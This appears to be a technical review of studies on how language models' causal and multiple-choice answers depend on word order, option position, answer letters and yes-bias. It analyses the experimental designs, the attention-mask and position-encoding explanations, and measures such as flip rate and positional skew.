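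The texts were divided into two groups by wording. The explicit group used words such as "because", "therefore" and "due to", and the implicit group used words such as "trigger", "lead to", "influence" and "stem from". The models generally did better with explicit wording. Putting the effect first significantly reduced the performance of some models, especially with implicit wording.

This supports the narrative results with more varied texts, but the difference between the groups has several possible causes. "Lead to" is almost as explicit as "due to", while "influence" and "encourage" make weaker claims than "because". A model that answers "no" when a sentence says one event influenced another may be applying a stricter definition of cause.

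Reversing the order also changes the grammar more in sentences with implicit wording. "Because" can introduce the cause at the beginning or end of a sentence, as in the two hammer sentences above, but "The storm triggered the flood" needs a passive verb, or a different one such as "stemmed from", to put the flood first. The larger drop for implicit wording could therefore come partly from the change in grammar, so sentences with "because" are a cleaner test of the effect of order.

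GPT-4o tended to report causal relations and Falcon-40B tended to reject them. Since most of the models with higher recall had lower precision, a model can appear good at finding causes partly because it answers "yes" more often.

In a related experiment, Wu and colleagues placed irrelevant material before, between or after the cause and effect. Material between them greatly reduced performance, with precision and recall falling gradually as the researchers inserted more, up to 150 words or ten other entities. Events at the two ends of a long chain are also far apart in the text, so distance is another possible reason for the decline in Yamin and colleagues' experiments. Reversing the sentence order keeps most distances about the same, so distance is a weaker explanation for the gap between forward and reverse tellings.

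Wu and colleagues see these results as a consequence of how language models work. A model calculates the probability of each word from all the words before it:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

A causal graph instead gives the probability of each variable from its direct causes, pa(Xᵢ):

P(X₁, …, X_n) = P(X₁ | pa(X₁)) · … · P(X_n | pa(X_n))

Suppose rain makes the ground wet and people walk carefully because the ground is wet. Once we know the ground is wet, also knowing that it rained doesn't help us predict how people walk. Wu and colleagues object that the word "rain" still affects a language model's predictions of the words about walking, and they conclude that such models have no theoretical basis for identifying causes.

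The conclusion is too strong. The first formula holds for any sequence of words, as they acknowledge, and a model can have access to an earlier word without relying on it. That formula also describes words in a text, while the causal formula describes events. The argument gives a reason to expect some sensitivity to word order, but no way to predict how much. In their experiment, only some models became significantly worse when the effect came first.

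### Active and passive questions

Putting a question in the passive voice reverses the order in which it names the two events. Allein and colleagues compared active and passive questions for the causal links that their nine models had generated about climate change.

Allein and colleagues measured disagreement in two ways. The Hamming distance is the share of links for which the two answers differ. The Jaccard dissimilarity divides the number of differing answers by the number of links that received at least one "yes". Both measures were between 0.09 and 0.24 for links in the direction the models had proposed, and between 0.25 and 0.51 for reversed links. They conclude that the models are susceptible to position heuristics.

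A model that always takes the first-named event as the cause would change its answer every time and score 1 on both measures. None of the nine models came close to scoring 1 on both, which is evidence against the idea that all models simply follow the order of mention in questions, though they may still have a weaker tendency to do so.

The low disagreement on the original links is not strong evidence of causal understanding either. The models answered "yes" for most of these links, and if a model always answered "yes", its two answers would never differ. If a model answers "yes" at random 90% of the time, its two answers will differ on only 18% of links.

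For the reversed links, the highest value, 0.51, must be a Jaccard dissimilarity, because that measure is never lower than the Hamming distance. The models said "yes" to around half of these links in the active wording. If the least consistent model said "yes" to around half in both wordings, 0.51 means that about 34% of its answers changed. Random guessing would change 50% of answers and give a Jaccard value of 0.67. So the model's answers were more stable than random guesses, but much of the disagreement could come from uncertainty about whether the reversed link was true.

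The direction of the changes would help to distinguish reliance on order of mention from uncertainty, but neither of the two measures records it. If models rely on order of mention, more answers should change from "yes" for the active wording to "no" for the passive than the other way round, whereas uncertainty should produce roughly equal numbers of each. Allein and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, so ordinary variation between runs may account for some of the disagreement.

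### Narration order and list order

The models in these causal experiments date from 2025 or earlier. In October 2026, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues tested newer models on a related problem, the order of events in time, in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave the models 360 short narratives with a list of the events in each. The models had to fill in a table showing how each pair of events was related in time, such as "before", "after" or "during". Flashbacks are a typical difficulty, as when a story describes an interview and only later mentions that someone had shortlisted the application in July.

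In 23.9% of the 80,406 pairs in which one event clearly happened before the other, the later event appears first in the story. The table shows accuracy for each order. The models often wrote rows of the wrong length, and missing answers count as wrong, which lowers all the scores. A fifth model, Mistral-Nemo, produced almost no usable answers.

| Model | Told in order of time | Told in reverse | Contradicts itself when the pair is swapped |
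|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 54.3% | 41.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 43.6% | 28.2% | 6.4% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 45.0% | 21.4% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 25.7% | 17.5% | 37.6% |

On pairs that mentioned the effect before the cause, about three quarters of the wrong answers from DeepSeek, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini followed the order in which the story mentioned the events, compared with 47% of Qwen's.

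These errors could also come from a habit of answering "before", which was correct for 60.7% of all scored pairs. The last column helps to distinguish the two explanations because each table asks about every pair twice, once from each event's side, so a model that always writes "before" would contradict itself every time. DeepSeek almost never contradicted itself, so always answering "before" cannot explain its errors, but the habit could explain some of Gemini's and Qwen's. The test is imperfect because a model can fill in the second answer by reversing the first without consulting the story again.

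The story and the list of events each put the events in an order, and the two orders agreed for 93.3% of pairs. Sakhawat and colleagues used the remaining pairs to separate the effects of the two orders, looking only at questions the models had answered. DeepSeek was right on 91% to 92% of pairs when at most one order was misleading and on 73.9% when both were. GPT-6-Luna followed the same pattern, falling to 71.1% when both were misleading. Gemini was right on only 37.5% and 23.2% of pairs in the two groups where the list order was misleading, whatever the order of the story. It seems to have relied on the list order, while the other two models made more errors only when both orders were misleading.

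The researchers' first analysis found no significant effect of telling events in reverse for any model, but it controlled for whether the correct answer was "before" or "after". The scored questions always mentioned the events in list order, so the correct answer was "after" exactly when the list put the later event first. Controlling for the answer therefore also removed the effect of the list's order, and any effect of the story's order could show up only in the few pairs where the story and the list ordered the events differently.

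A second analysis tested whether two misleading orders together lower the odds of a correct answer more than their separate effects would predict. They did for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, whose odds were 0.22, 0.10 and 0.20 times the predicted odds. The estimate for GPT-6-Luna was 0.47, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 1.47, so the data are compatible with a large effect or none. Sakhawat and colleagues specified the hypothesis about reverse telling in advance but not this second analysis, so its results are weaker evidence than those of a planned test.

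The study also compares different pairs of events rather than the same pair told in two ways, so flashbacks may be harder for reasons other than order. Stories with many flashbacks also tend to differ in length from those with few. The task doesn't test causal judgments either. A model that misplaces a flashback may also mistake an effect for a cause, but a word like "because" can show the causal direction even when the timing is unclear.

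If a causal test tells a story backwards but then lists its events from first cause to last effect, the model can get the right answer by following the order of the list. Yamin and colleagues avoided this in the CauseNet experiment by listing the events in random order when they asked for a graph.

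## How models come to rely on order

A language model can become sensitive to order through its training text and the way it processes text. For causal questions, the most direct evidence about training text comes from Joshi and colleagues, who named the position heuristic in this field in 2024. They trained a model on sentences about invented events, so it had no causal facts to recall, and controlled which event each sentence mentioned first.

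### An artificial world of 100 events

The events have names such as "event7" and "event28", and a hidden causal graph records which of the 100 events cause which. The training text consists of short scenarios about events from this graph. They can contain three kinds of sentence:

- temporal, such as "event7 preceded event28"
- spatial, such as a statement that two events happened in different places
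- counterfactual, about whether one event would have happened without the other

The main experiment used only temporal sentences. Joshi and colleagues generated 40,000 scenarios, kept 4,000 for validation and used the other 36,000 to fine-tune (further train) Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters.

Each pair of events had three possible statements (X causes Y, Y causes X, no causal link). A statement's score was the probability that the model would complete it with the right event number, such as "2" after "event1 can cause event", averaged over several wordings. The statement with the highest score counted as the model's answer. Guessing would pick each statement a third of the time. X caused Y in the hidden graph for every test pair, so "X causes Y" was always the correct answer. The published percentages imply that there were 108 pairs.

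### Scores that follow word order

Joshi and colleagues trained one model on sentences that always named the earlier event first and another on sentences that always named it second. The table shows how often each model chose "X causes Y".

| Training sentences | Tested as "X causes Y" | Tested as "Y is caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
| X first ("X preceded Y") | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| Y first ("Y followed X") | 0% | 100% |

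The high and low scores both come from word order. The training text gives only the order of events, with X before Y. This rules out Y as the cause of X, but X may have caused Y or the two may be unrelated. A tester who used only the active wording would wrongly conclude that the first model is excellent at causal inference and the second is hopeless, or the reverse if they used only the passive wording.

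The scoring method helps to explain the numbers. Training on "event1 preceded event2" teaches a model to predict "2" after "event1". The test sentence "event1 can cause event…" requires the same prediction, while "event2 is caused by event…" requires predicting "1" after "event2", which no training sentence about the pair required. When the researchers replaced the causal wording with neutral wording such as "X is related to Y", the results hardly changed. The first model scored 98.14% and 0.92%, and the second again scored 0% and 100%.

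Joshi and colleagues summarize the result as a tendency to infer that X causes Y when the text mentions X first, but the results for the passive wording do not fit that summary. After X-first training, a model that took the first-mentioned event as the cause would choose X as the cause in both wordings. The trained model instead almost always preferred "X is caused by Y", which keeps X first but makes Y the cause, the one answer that the training text rules out. When the test mixed both word orders, this model chose "X causes Y" for only 23.14% of pairs, which is below chance. The model learned to prefer sentences that name the events in the familiar order, which is not quite the order-of-mention heuristic.

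The spatial sentences show the same thing even more clearly, because being in the same place has no direction. After training on spatial sentences that always named X first, the model chose "X causes Y" for 90.5% of unrelated events in the active wording and 6.5% in the passive. It gave the correct answer, no causal link, for at most 3.5% in either wording.

### Reversed sentences and larger models

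The simplest remedy is to vary the order in the training text. Joshi and colleagues replaced 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the temporal sentences with sentences in the opposite order, and even the smaller shares reduced the gap between the two test wordings. Larger models did not help, since Llama 2 13B and 70B also learned only the word order when every training sentence put X first.

The gap also depended on the amount of training text. With 4,500 scenarios instead of 36,000, the model trained on X-first sentences scored 52.77% in the active wording and 35.18% in the passive, so the gap shrank from 91 points to 18. The gap after Y-first training fell only from 100 points to 91. Pairs that appeared more often in the smaller training set tended to show a larger gap.

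Joshi and colleagues suspect that models learn the same habit from ordinary text. Llama 2's training data are not public, so they searched the Pile, a large public text collection, for 40 familiar causal pairs such as smoking and lung cancer. When the cause and the effect appeared within 50 characters of each other, the cause came first 60.77% of the time.

That imbalance is mild, with 39% of cases in the other order. The most mixed version of the experiment had about the same share, and a much smaller share was enough to weaken the effect. Some pairs may still appear almost always in one order, and the average includes phrases that make no causal claim. Still, models probably learn a weaker preference for naming causes first from ordinary text than Llama 2 learned from the artificial scenarios.

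### The post hoc fallacy

When the training sentences used both orders equally often, the model could no longer rely on word order and began to use their meaning. After training on sentences in which X happened before Y, it correctly concluded that Y does not cause X for 76.85% of pairs, compared with 50% by guessing. But it also tended to commit the post hoc fallacy, inferring that X causes Y because X happened first.

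Joshi and colleagues count "X causes Y" as an error here, although they counted the same answer as correct in the word-order experiment. The answer is true in the hidden graph but does not follow from the text. A tester who checks answers only against the hidden graph would therefore count the fallacy as correct reasoning.

The main test for the post hoc fallacy has three options, and any rate of "X causes Y" answers above 33.3% counts as evidence of the fallacy. That threshold is too low, because a model that correctly rules out "Y causes X" and guesses between the other two options would choose "X causes Y" half the time. A second test is more convincing because it offers only "X causes Y" and "X does not cause Y", and the order in time rules out neither. Llama 2 7B chose "X causes Y" for 71.29% of pairs in that test, well above the 50% expected from guessing. In the three-option test,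 the error became more common as model size increased from 7B to 70B.

Counterfactual sentences had less effect, although they support a causal conclusion. If Y would not have happened without X, then X is a cause of Y. After training on such sentences, the model chose "X causes Y" for only 54.62% of pairs in the two-option test, which is close to guessing. The wording may partly explain this. Some sentences meant to deny a causal link say that one event would still happen without another if the first had "no other causes", which suggests that the second event is a cause.

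More training reduced the fallacy. Joshi and colleagues added explicit statements about some pairs, such as "event10 can cause event12" and "event6 does not cause event8". The model then chose "no causal link" more often than "X causes Y" for causal pairs without such a statement. The researchers conclude that it had learned that order in time does not prove causation. But a general shift toward "no causal link" would produce the same result, and that answer is false for all of these pairs. The text supports the answer "cannot tell", which was not an option.

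### From fine-tuning to prompting

These experiments show that word order alone can produce both very high and very low causal scores, but not how large the effect is in current models. Llama 2 is old, numbered events carry none of the meaning of real ones, and the model had to recall sentences from training, whereas most causal tests put the evidence in the prompt. Joshi and colleagues chose fine-tuning with a different use in mind, such as training a model on medical journals and then asking it what causes what.

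Whether a model reads information in its prompt or learns it through fine-tuning affects how well it handles reversed wording. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compared the two methods using the same information and found that models generally drew more flexible conclusions from a prompt. Fine-tuned models can fail at simple reversals of what they learned, although they sometimes succeed when the reversed fact belongs to a larger body of connected knowledge. A result as extreme as 0% against 100% is therefore less likely when the passage is in the prompt. When Allein and colleagues tested nine later models with active and passive questions, none changed its answer every time.

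### The attention mask and position encoding

The way models process text can also make their answers depend on order. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token's representation with a weighted average of information from other tokens. For token i, the weight on token j is

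weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d), with the sum over all m ≤ i

Here q and k are lists of d numbers that the model computes from the tokens' representations. The condition m ≤ i, called the causal mask, means that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. "Causal" here does not refer to cause and effect between events. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the mask is there because models learn by predicting the next token, and without it they could use that token when making the prediction.

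The formula contains no measure of distance, so models add position encoding. The most popular kind, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates q and k by angles proportional to their positions. The weight then depends on how far apart the two tokens are, and it tends to be higher when they are close.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, point out that only a transformer's attention mask and position encoding can make its output depend on the order of two segments, such as two answer options, because the other operations handle each token separately and give the same result wherever it stands. They argue that the mask generally favors earlier text and the position encoding RoPE favors text close to the end, where the model writes its answer.

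To see why the mask favors earlier text, suppose there are three tokens and each gives equal weight to itself and every earlier token. After one layer, the third token's representation is an equal mix of all three. The second layer averages the three tokens' new representations, which all contain some of the first token, so the first token's share of the mix rises to 61%, while the second's falls to 28% and the third's to 11%. After three layers, the first token's share is 79%. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that in a simplified network without position encoding, this share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows.

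Real models also have residual connections, which carry each token's own representation from layer to layer and so preserve the last token's influence. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) calculates that the mask and these connections alone give an untrained model a U-shaped pattern, in which text at the beginning and end has much more influence than text in the middle. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) add position encoding and also often find U-shaped patterns.

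Training can strengthen or weaken these tendencies. Wu, Wang and colleagues trained small networks to find an answer among eight items. When the answer was equally likely to be anywhere, deeper networks favored earlier items more strongly. The networks favored both ends, in a U-shape, only when the training data placed the answers there and the network had position encoding. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) likewise attributes the U-shape to what the training tasks require a model to retrieve, though the architecture affects its size. The calculations for untrained models describe how much influence a token can have, so they do not contradict these results, but they are a poor guide to which option a trained model will favor.

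### PINE and the order of segments

Wang and colleagues used their analysis to design PINE, a method that removes the effect of order without retraining the model. The user first marks the segments whose order should not matter, such as two candidate answers. PINE then makes two changes:

1. Every segment can draw on all the others, including later ones. Within a segment, tokens still draw only on earlier tokens, so the order of words keeps its meaning.
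2. The segments lose their original positions. For each token, PINE calculates which segments are most relevant without using position encoding, and treats those as the closest.

Neither step uses the order in the prompt, so the output is provably the same for every order and the flip rate is zero. The first change seems to matter more for accuracy. In a test with ten retrieved documents, leaving out the second change lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points on average, although the proof requires both changes.

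The researchers tested PINE on RewardBench, a collection of tasks in which a model picks the better of two replies. Without PINE, swapping the replies changed between 10.2% (Llama 3 70B) and 39.2% (Qwen 1.5 4B) of answers. Models also differed in which position they preferred. Qwen 1.5 4B was right 29.5% of the time when the better reply came first and 76.6% when it came second, while Qwen 1.5 110B scored 87.2% and 75.7%. Both models have a causal mask and position encoding, so these features can't by themselves determine which position a model prefers.

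Another experiment tests whether the mask and RoPE create opposite biases. The researchers blocked all attention between the two replies, which should remove the mask's bias toward the first reply and leave RoPE's bias toward the second. The table shows accuracy on the reasoning tasks.

| Model | Normal, better reply first | Normal, better reply second | Blocked, better reply first | Blocked, better reply second |
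|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 43.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 62.1% | 54.3% | 60.7% | 44.1% |

As predicted, Llama 3 8B's preference switched from the first reply to the second. But Qwen 1.5 7B's preference for the first reply grew from 8 points to 17, so the explanation is incomplete even for this simple task.

PINE's effect on accuracy is also less clear than its effect on flips. On the reasoning tasks, it raised the scores of the eight Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5 models by an average of 7.3 points over a baseline with the replies in random order. But some of those baseline scores are lower than expected. Llama 3 8B scored 80.3% in one fixed order and 66.0% in the other, so a random mixture should give about 73%, but the reported figure is 65.3%. PINE's mean gain over the average of the two fixed orders is 3.2 points, and Llama 3 8B gains almost nothing. PINE took about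 twice as long as normal processing for two replies and eight times as long for 20 documents. It also requires access to the model's internal calculations, so outside testers can't use it on a model they reach only through a company's interface.

### Options that come before the passage

The mask has a more predictable effect when a prompt puts the answer options before the passage. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested 21 small open models on four sets of reading questions in two layouts. The models averaged 69.26% accuracy when the passage came first and 54.54% when it came last, which was about the same as with no passage at all.

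In that layout, the mask prevents the representations of the options from containing anything about the passage. The model can compare the two only afterwards, when it produces its answer. Ok and Lee tested this explanation by changing what the options could draw on:

| Layout and change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage first | 69.26% |
| Passage first, options prevented from drawing on it | 42.46% |
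| Passage last | 54.54% |
| Passage last, option representations copied from the passage-first layout | 60.49% |
| Passage last, options repeated after it | 62.76% |

All three changes had the predicted effect, but the sizes of the effects suggest that other factors matter too. Preventing the options from drawing on the passage lowered accuracy well below the passage-last score. The options lack the same information in both cases, so the change probably disrupted the models in other ways. Repeating the options closed just over half of the gap, even though the second copy could draw on the whole passage.

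The evidence supports two other explanations less well. Five worked examples raised accuracy by only 3.1 points, though they should have helped more if the problem were unfamiliarity with the passage-last layout. The models also repeated the options correctly 94.7% of the time with the passage last and 93.5% with it first, so the problem was not a failure to recall the options.

Results from other architectures also suggest that left-to-right processing in general causes the gap. FalconMamba-7B, which reads from left to right without using attention, had a gap of 18.5 points. The gap was 2.30 points for Flan-T5, which reads the whole prompt in both directions, and close to zero for Dream, which fills in text in several passes. BERT and similar models had no gap either, but Ok and Lee indicate that they answered almost at random, so they had little accuracy to lose.

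The effect persists in Gemini 3 Flash, a newer commercial model. When the passage came after the options, the model scored 11.84 points lower if it answered directly, but only 1.97 points lower if it reasoned step by step. Reasoning adds tokens after the passage and the options, and those tokens can draw on both.

The loss from putting the passage last also depended on which option was correct. It was 22.4 points for A, 20.5 for B, 19.2 for C and 9.9 for D. The mask cuts off all four options from the passage equally, which weighs against Ok and Lee's suggestion that D loses least because it is closest to the passage. The same pattern would appear if the models guessed more often with the passage last and tended to guess D. Moving the passage can therefore change how much a model relies on option position, and a swap test in one layout may not predict the result in the other.

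### Which heuristics these accounts explain

In the option-position heuristic, swapping the options can change the answer because of the model's architecture. If option A is "The hammer caused the broken toe" and option B is the reverse, the representation of B can include information from A, but not the other way around. Swapping them therefore changes the calculation even though the prompt contains the same statements. Which position a model prefers depends on its training, as the differences within the Qwen family show. A preference for the letter A itself, wherever it appears in the list, needs a separate explanation.

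The attention mask is a weaker explanation for the order-of-mention heuristic, because it doesn't require a model to treat whichever event is mentioned first as the cause. In "He broke his toe because he dropped a hammer", every token after the sentence can draw on both events and the word "because", so the information about causal direction is available. GPT-4o used this information when it extracted correct causal graphs from many effect-first stories.

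A better explanation for models' reliance on order is that training text more often names the cause first. Chi and colleagues argue that next-token prediction can lead a model to wrongly treat the order of a sentence as causal order, especially when the content is unfamiliar. This would fit the larger errors on effect-first stories that conflict with what a model learned in training. But no experiment reviewed here traces those errors to the share of cause-first sentences in a model's training data. Llama 2's preference for a familiar word order is related evidence, but it does not demonstrate this link.

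The two influences may also combine. *C²DLM* (2025) trained models on artificial reasoning texts and found that left-to-right models performed less consistently when outcomes came before their causes. Diffusion models, which can fill in words in any order, were less affected by this reversal but did notably worse than left-to-right models when the texts followed causal order. Removing the left-to-right constraint can reduce sensitivity to order without improving causal reasoning.

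Neither account explains why models tend to give the same answer to both questions in a reversed-direction pair, because a preference for familiar word order would favor one direction over the other.

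## Separating position from uncertainty, a yes habit and recalled facts

A model that answers "yes" to both "Did the dropped hammer cause the broken toe?" and "Did the broken toe cause the dropped hammer?" fails the pair, but a tester can't tell why from these two answers alone. The model may have followed the order in which each question names the events, guessed, or answered "yes" as it does to every question. In other pairs, it may have repeated a familiar fact despite evidence against it, or its activations may have contained the right answer while its output did not. These explanations predict different responses when the question is changed again, so a tester can often tell them apart with a few extra prompts.

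### Uncertainty

In 2023, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured that order matters most when a model gives its leading choices similar probabilities and also favors certain slots. The earlier odds example for partial knowledge shows how these conditions work together. Suppose the content favors the hammer by odds of r to 1, and being in the first slot multiplies an option's odds by t.

If a model always picks its most probable option, reordering the options changes its answer only if r is smaller than t. With a slight slot preference of t = 1.1, the model flips on a question with r = 1.05 but not on one with r = 3. If t is exactly 1, it never flips, however close the options are. Uncertainty therefore makes it easier for a slot preference to change such a model's answer, but can't cause a flip on its own. Uncertainty alone can cause flips in a model that picks its answers partly at random.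 If r and t are both 1, two runs of that model disagree half the time, whether or not the order changes.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* gives an example of a near-tie. Ok and colleagues asked Phi-3-mini what type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical, and rotated the options through the four slots. The model answered A all four times. In the three orders where "heat" was not at A, it still received 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability, while the wrong option at A received 56%, 56% and 68%.

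Across 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues measured the gap between the two most probable options in one order and checked whether it predicted flips. In the median combination of model and benchmark, a randomly chosen flipping question had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen stable one 85% of the time. The figure was still 76% among questions that a model got wrong in every order, so a small gap is more than a sign that the model will answer incorrectly. This correlation supports the conjecture, but they leave open whether the uncertainty causes the flips.

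They also found that flip rates fall as accuracy rises, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Part of this is arithmetic, because the error rate limits the flip rate. On two-option benchmarks, this limit alone would produce a correlation of about −0.76, and the observed correlation was −0.74. On four-option benchmarks where accuracy was 75% or lower, the error rate doesn't limit the flip rate, yet the correlation was −0.88. The link with accuracy is therefore more than arithmetic for four options, but the two-option results add no evidence of a link beyond arithmetic.

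A more direct test changes the uncertainty and watches what happens to the answers. Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, did this with 7,609 reading questions in Italian, each with two options. They used three versions:

- the question with its passage, the correct answer and a plausible wrong one
- the same question and options without the passage
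- the question with two wrong answers that had nothing to do with it

The researchers asked each question in both orders and tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Phi-4 14B, Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2. Position bias was almost absent when the models had the passage, and it grew as the researchers removed the grounds for choosing an answer. It was also strong on two sets of subjective comparisons, one of them about which reply on a debating forum was more persuasive.

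The comparison between the versions with and without the passage is the most useful, because only the evidence changes. In the version with two irrelevant answers, a flip is not an error, since neither option is right. Three conditions without a numerical scale of uncertainty can't establish that the growth is exponential, as Labruna and colleagues describe it. Their result still suggests that causal tests could include a check in which the options are swapped again with the passage removed. If the flip rate barely changes, the model was probably making little use of the passage.

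A similar comparison is possible between languages within one model. Li and colleagues found that when Qwen3-30B-MoE reasoned step by step, it was about equally accurate in every slot on English questions, but not on Arabic, Japanese or Spanish ones. Weaker knowledge in those languages would explain this, although the languages also differ in script and amount of training text.

For models that sample their answers, the main check is still to compare repeated prompts with reordered ones. Ok and colleagues did this with three recent OpenAI models, asking for one-letter answers to 535 exam questions from MMLU.

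| Model | Answers that differ when the same prompt runs twice | Answers that differ between two orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Of the three models, only GPT-6-Luna changed its answers significantly more often when the order changed than when the prompt stayed the same. Its answer changed at least once across four orders on 34.2% of the questions, but this overstates its sensitivity to order, because about four fifths of its disagreement between two orders would also occur between two identical prompts. None of the models showed a detectable preference for a slot.

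### Flip rate and positional skew

Many studies summarize position bias in one number, the standard deviation of the shares of answers that go to each slot. Ok and colleagues call it the pooled SD and prove that it combines two separate things. When each question appears in every rotation of its options, a model that sticks to one option picks each slot exactly once, so its stable questions spread evenly over the slots. Only the flipping questions can make the overall shares uneven. If u is the even share, g the share of the flipping questions' answers in a slot and FL the flip rate, the share of all answers in that slot is

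f = (1 − FL) · u + FL · g

Subtracting u from both sides gives f − u = FL · (g − u), and therefore

pooled SD = flip rate × positional skew

where the positional skew is the standard deviation of the slot shares among the flipping questions. The calculation needs no answer key.

In the earlier example of 200 items, the model flipped on 30% of them and picked the first slot on 75% of those flips. With two slots, shares of 75% and 25% have a standard deviation of 0.25, so the pooled SD is 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075. A model that flips on only 15% of the items but picks the first slot every time has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the same pooled SD. Both models put 57.5% of their answers in the first slot, even though the first gives unstable answers twice as often and the second has a fixed habit on the questions it can't settle.

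Real models can also reach nearly the same pooled SD from opposite combinations of the two factors, as Qwen2.5-72B did on everyday physics questions and Llama 3.2 3B did on logic questions. The flip rate tracks accuracy closely, whereas the skew's rank correlation with accuracy is only −0.33. A low score on either factor alone doesn't rule out order effects. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) had already pointed out that a model that ignores order has no overall slot preference, but a model without an overall preference may still be sensitive to order.

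The identity describes the answers, not their cause. A high skew shows that the effect mostly runs in one direction. A low skew with many flips could come from preferences that differ between questions and cancel out.

The decomposition also helps to judge the accuracy band, roughly 60% to 95%, in which Tamba could detect position bias. The limit on flips explains the upper end, but the lower end is less convincing. Ok and colleagues found that the pooled SD tends to keep growing as accuracy falls, with a rank correlation of about −0.76 when they measured accuracy on separate questions. Tamba's test was also small, so the lower limit may not apply to other models.

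Tamba also reports two slot patterns. Weaker models chose each option less often than the one before it, from A to D, which the paper attributes to processing load. In a narrow range of ability, only the rate of choosing D dropped, which the paper attributes to ambiguous content. Slot patterns can't establish either cause, but a single figure for position bias would hide the difference between them. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) treats the accuracy band as a reason for caution. Its 0.6-billion-parameter model falls below the band, its 1.7-billion-parameter model falls in the lower part, and the paper makes no claim about stronger models.

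### A liking for the letter A

An ordinary swap moves the option texts but leaves the letters in place, so "A" always labels the first slot. A preference for the letter A then produces the same answers as a preference for the first slot. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* identified the letters as a main cause of uneven choices. Ok and colleagues support the broader link between a general preference among the letters and the skew. They estimated each model's preference from 5% of the questions, and it closely matched the direction in which the flipping answers leaned on the rest. When they divided this preference out of the probabilities, the skew fell by about 36% and the flip rate by about 2%. But each letter in their tests also always labeled the same slot, so the preference they estimated may be for the letters or for the slots.

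Separating the two requires some prompts where A is not first. The table uses both directions of the hammer example, and its last two columns show which event the model would name as the cause.

| Prompt | First line | Second line | Model that likes A | Model that likes the first slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. The hammer caused the toe | B. The toe caused the hammer | hammer | hammer |
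| Texts swapped | A. The toe caused the hammer | B. The hammer caused the toe | toe | toe |
| Letters swapped | B. The hammer caused the toe | A. The toe caused the hammer | toe | hammer |
| Whole lines swapped | B. The toe caused the hammer | A. The hammer caused the toe | hammer | toe |

Swapping only the letters changes the answer of a model that favors A, while swapping whole lines changes the answer of a model that favors the first slot. A model that answers from the content names the hammer all four times. The order of the lines also determines which event comes first, so a tester still needs the passive wordings to separate a bias toward the first slot from the order-of-mention heuristic.

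In a November 2026 audit, *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde applied the letter swap to models that return a choice with probabilities instead of text. The audit tests for social bias, not causal reasoning, but the procedure applies directly to causal questions. On three-option questions about rich and poor people, they compared how often the chosen text changed under each kind of swap.

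| Model | Texts swapped | Letters swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Von | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Jev | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Clef-flash | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Clef | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| Laya | 28.8% | 8.7% |

Mozo Quesada and colleagues conclude that the letters cause most of the instability in the two Clef models, while Laya responds mainly to position. The conclusion about Laya is well supported, because a model that reacted only to letters would flip equally often in both columns. For the Clef models, however, the similar totals could come from flips on different questions. Both swaps pair the same text with the same letter, so a model that reacted only to letters should change its answers to exactly the same questions.

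Letters are not necessarily neutral labels, and words are even less neutral. When the researchers labeled the options "poor", "rich" and "unknown" instead of A, B and C, Laya kept its original choice on 77.8% of the questions, compared with 91.3% after the letter swap. A causal test that labels its options "cause" and "effect" risks the same problem.

Ordinary variation between runs can't explain flips of this size in the models that the researchers reran. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, reordering and regrouping the requests changed at most 4.2% of its choices, while swapping the options changed between 38% and 73%, depending on the topic.

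### A fixed yes or no

The same audit shows that a constant answer can easily look like sensitivity to order. Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave models 1,508 pairs of similar sentences, one more stereotypical than the other, and asked "Is sentence 1 more stereotypical than sentence 2?" They then swapped the sentences and asked again. The two questions have the same structure as a reversed-direction pair, since the correct answer changes from "yes" to "no" while the form of the question stays the same.

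| Model | Identifies the stereotype when it comes first | Identifies it when it comes second | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0% | 0.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.2% | 10.2% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82.6% | 80.7% | 51.0% |

The last column follows from the other two. A model identifies the stereotype by answering "yes" when it comes first and "no" when it comes second. The difference between the two accuracies is therefore

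accuracy when first − accuracy when second = 2 × share of "yes" answers − 1

For Qwen3.5-4B, the difference is 83 points, which equals 2 × 91.5% − 100%. In this design, the apparent effect of order only measures how far the model leans toward "yes" or "no". A tester who used only one order would conclude that Qwen3.5-9B recognizes either every stereotype or almost none. Averaging the two orders gives about 50%, which correctly shows that the model can't distinguish the sentences but doesn't explain why.

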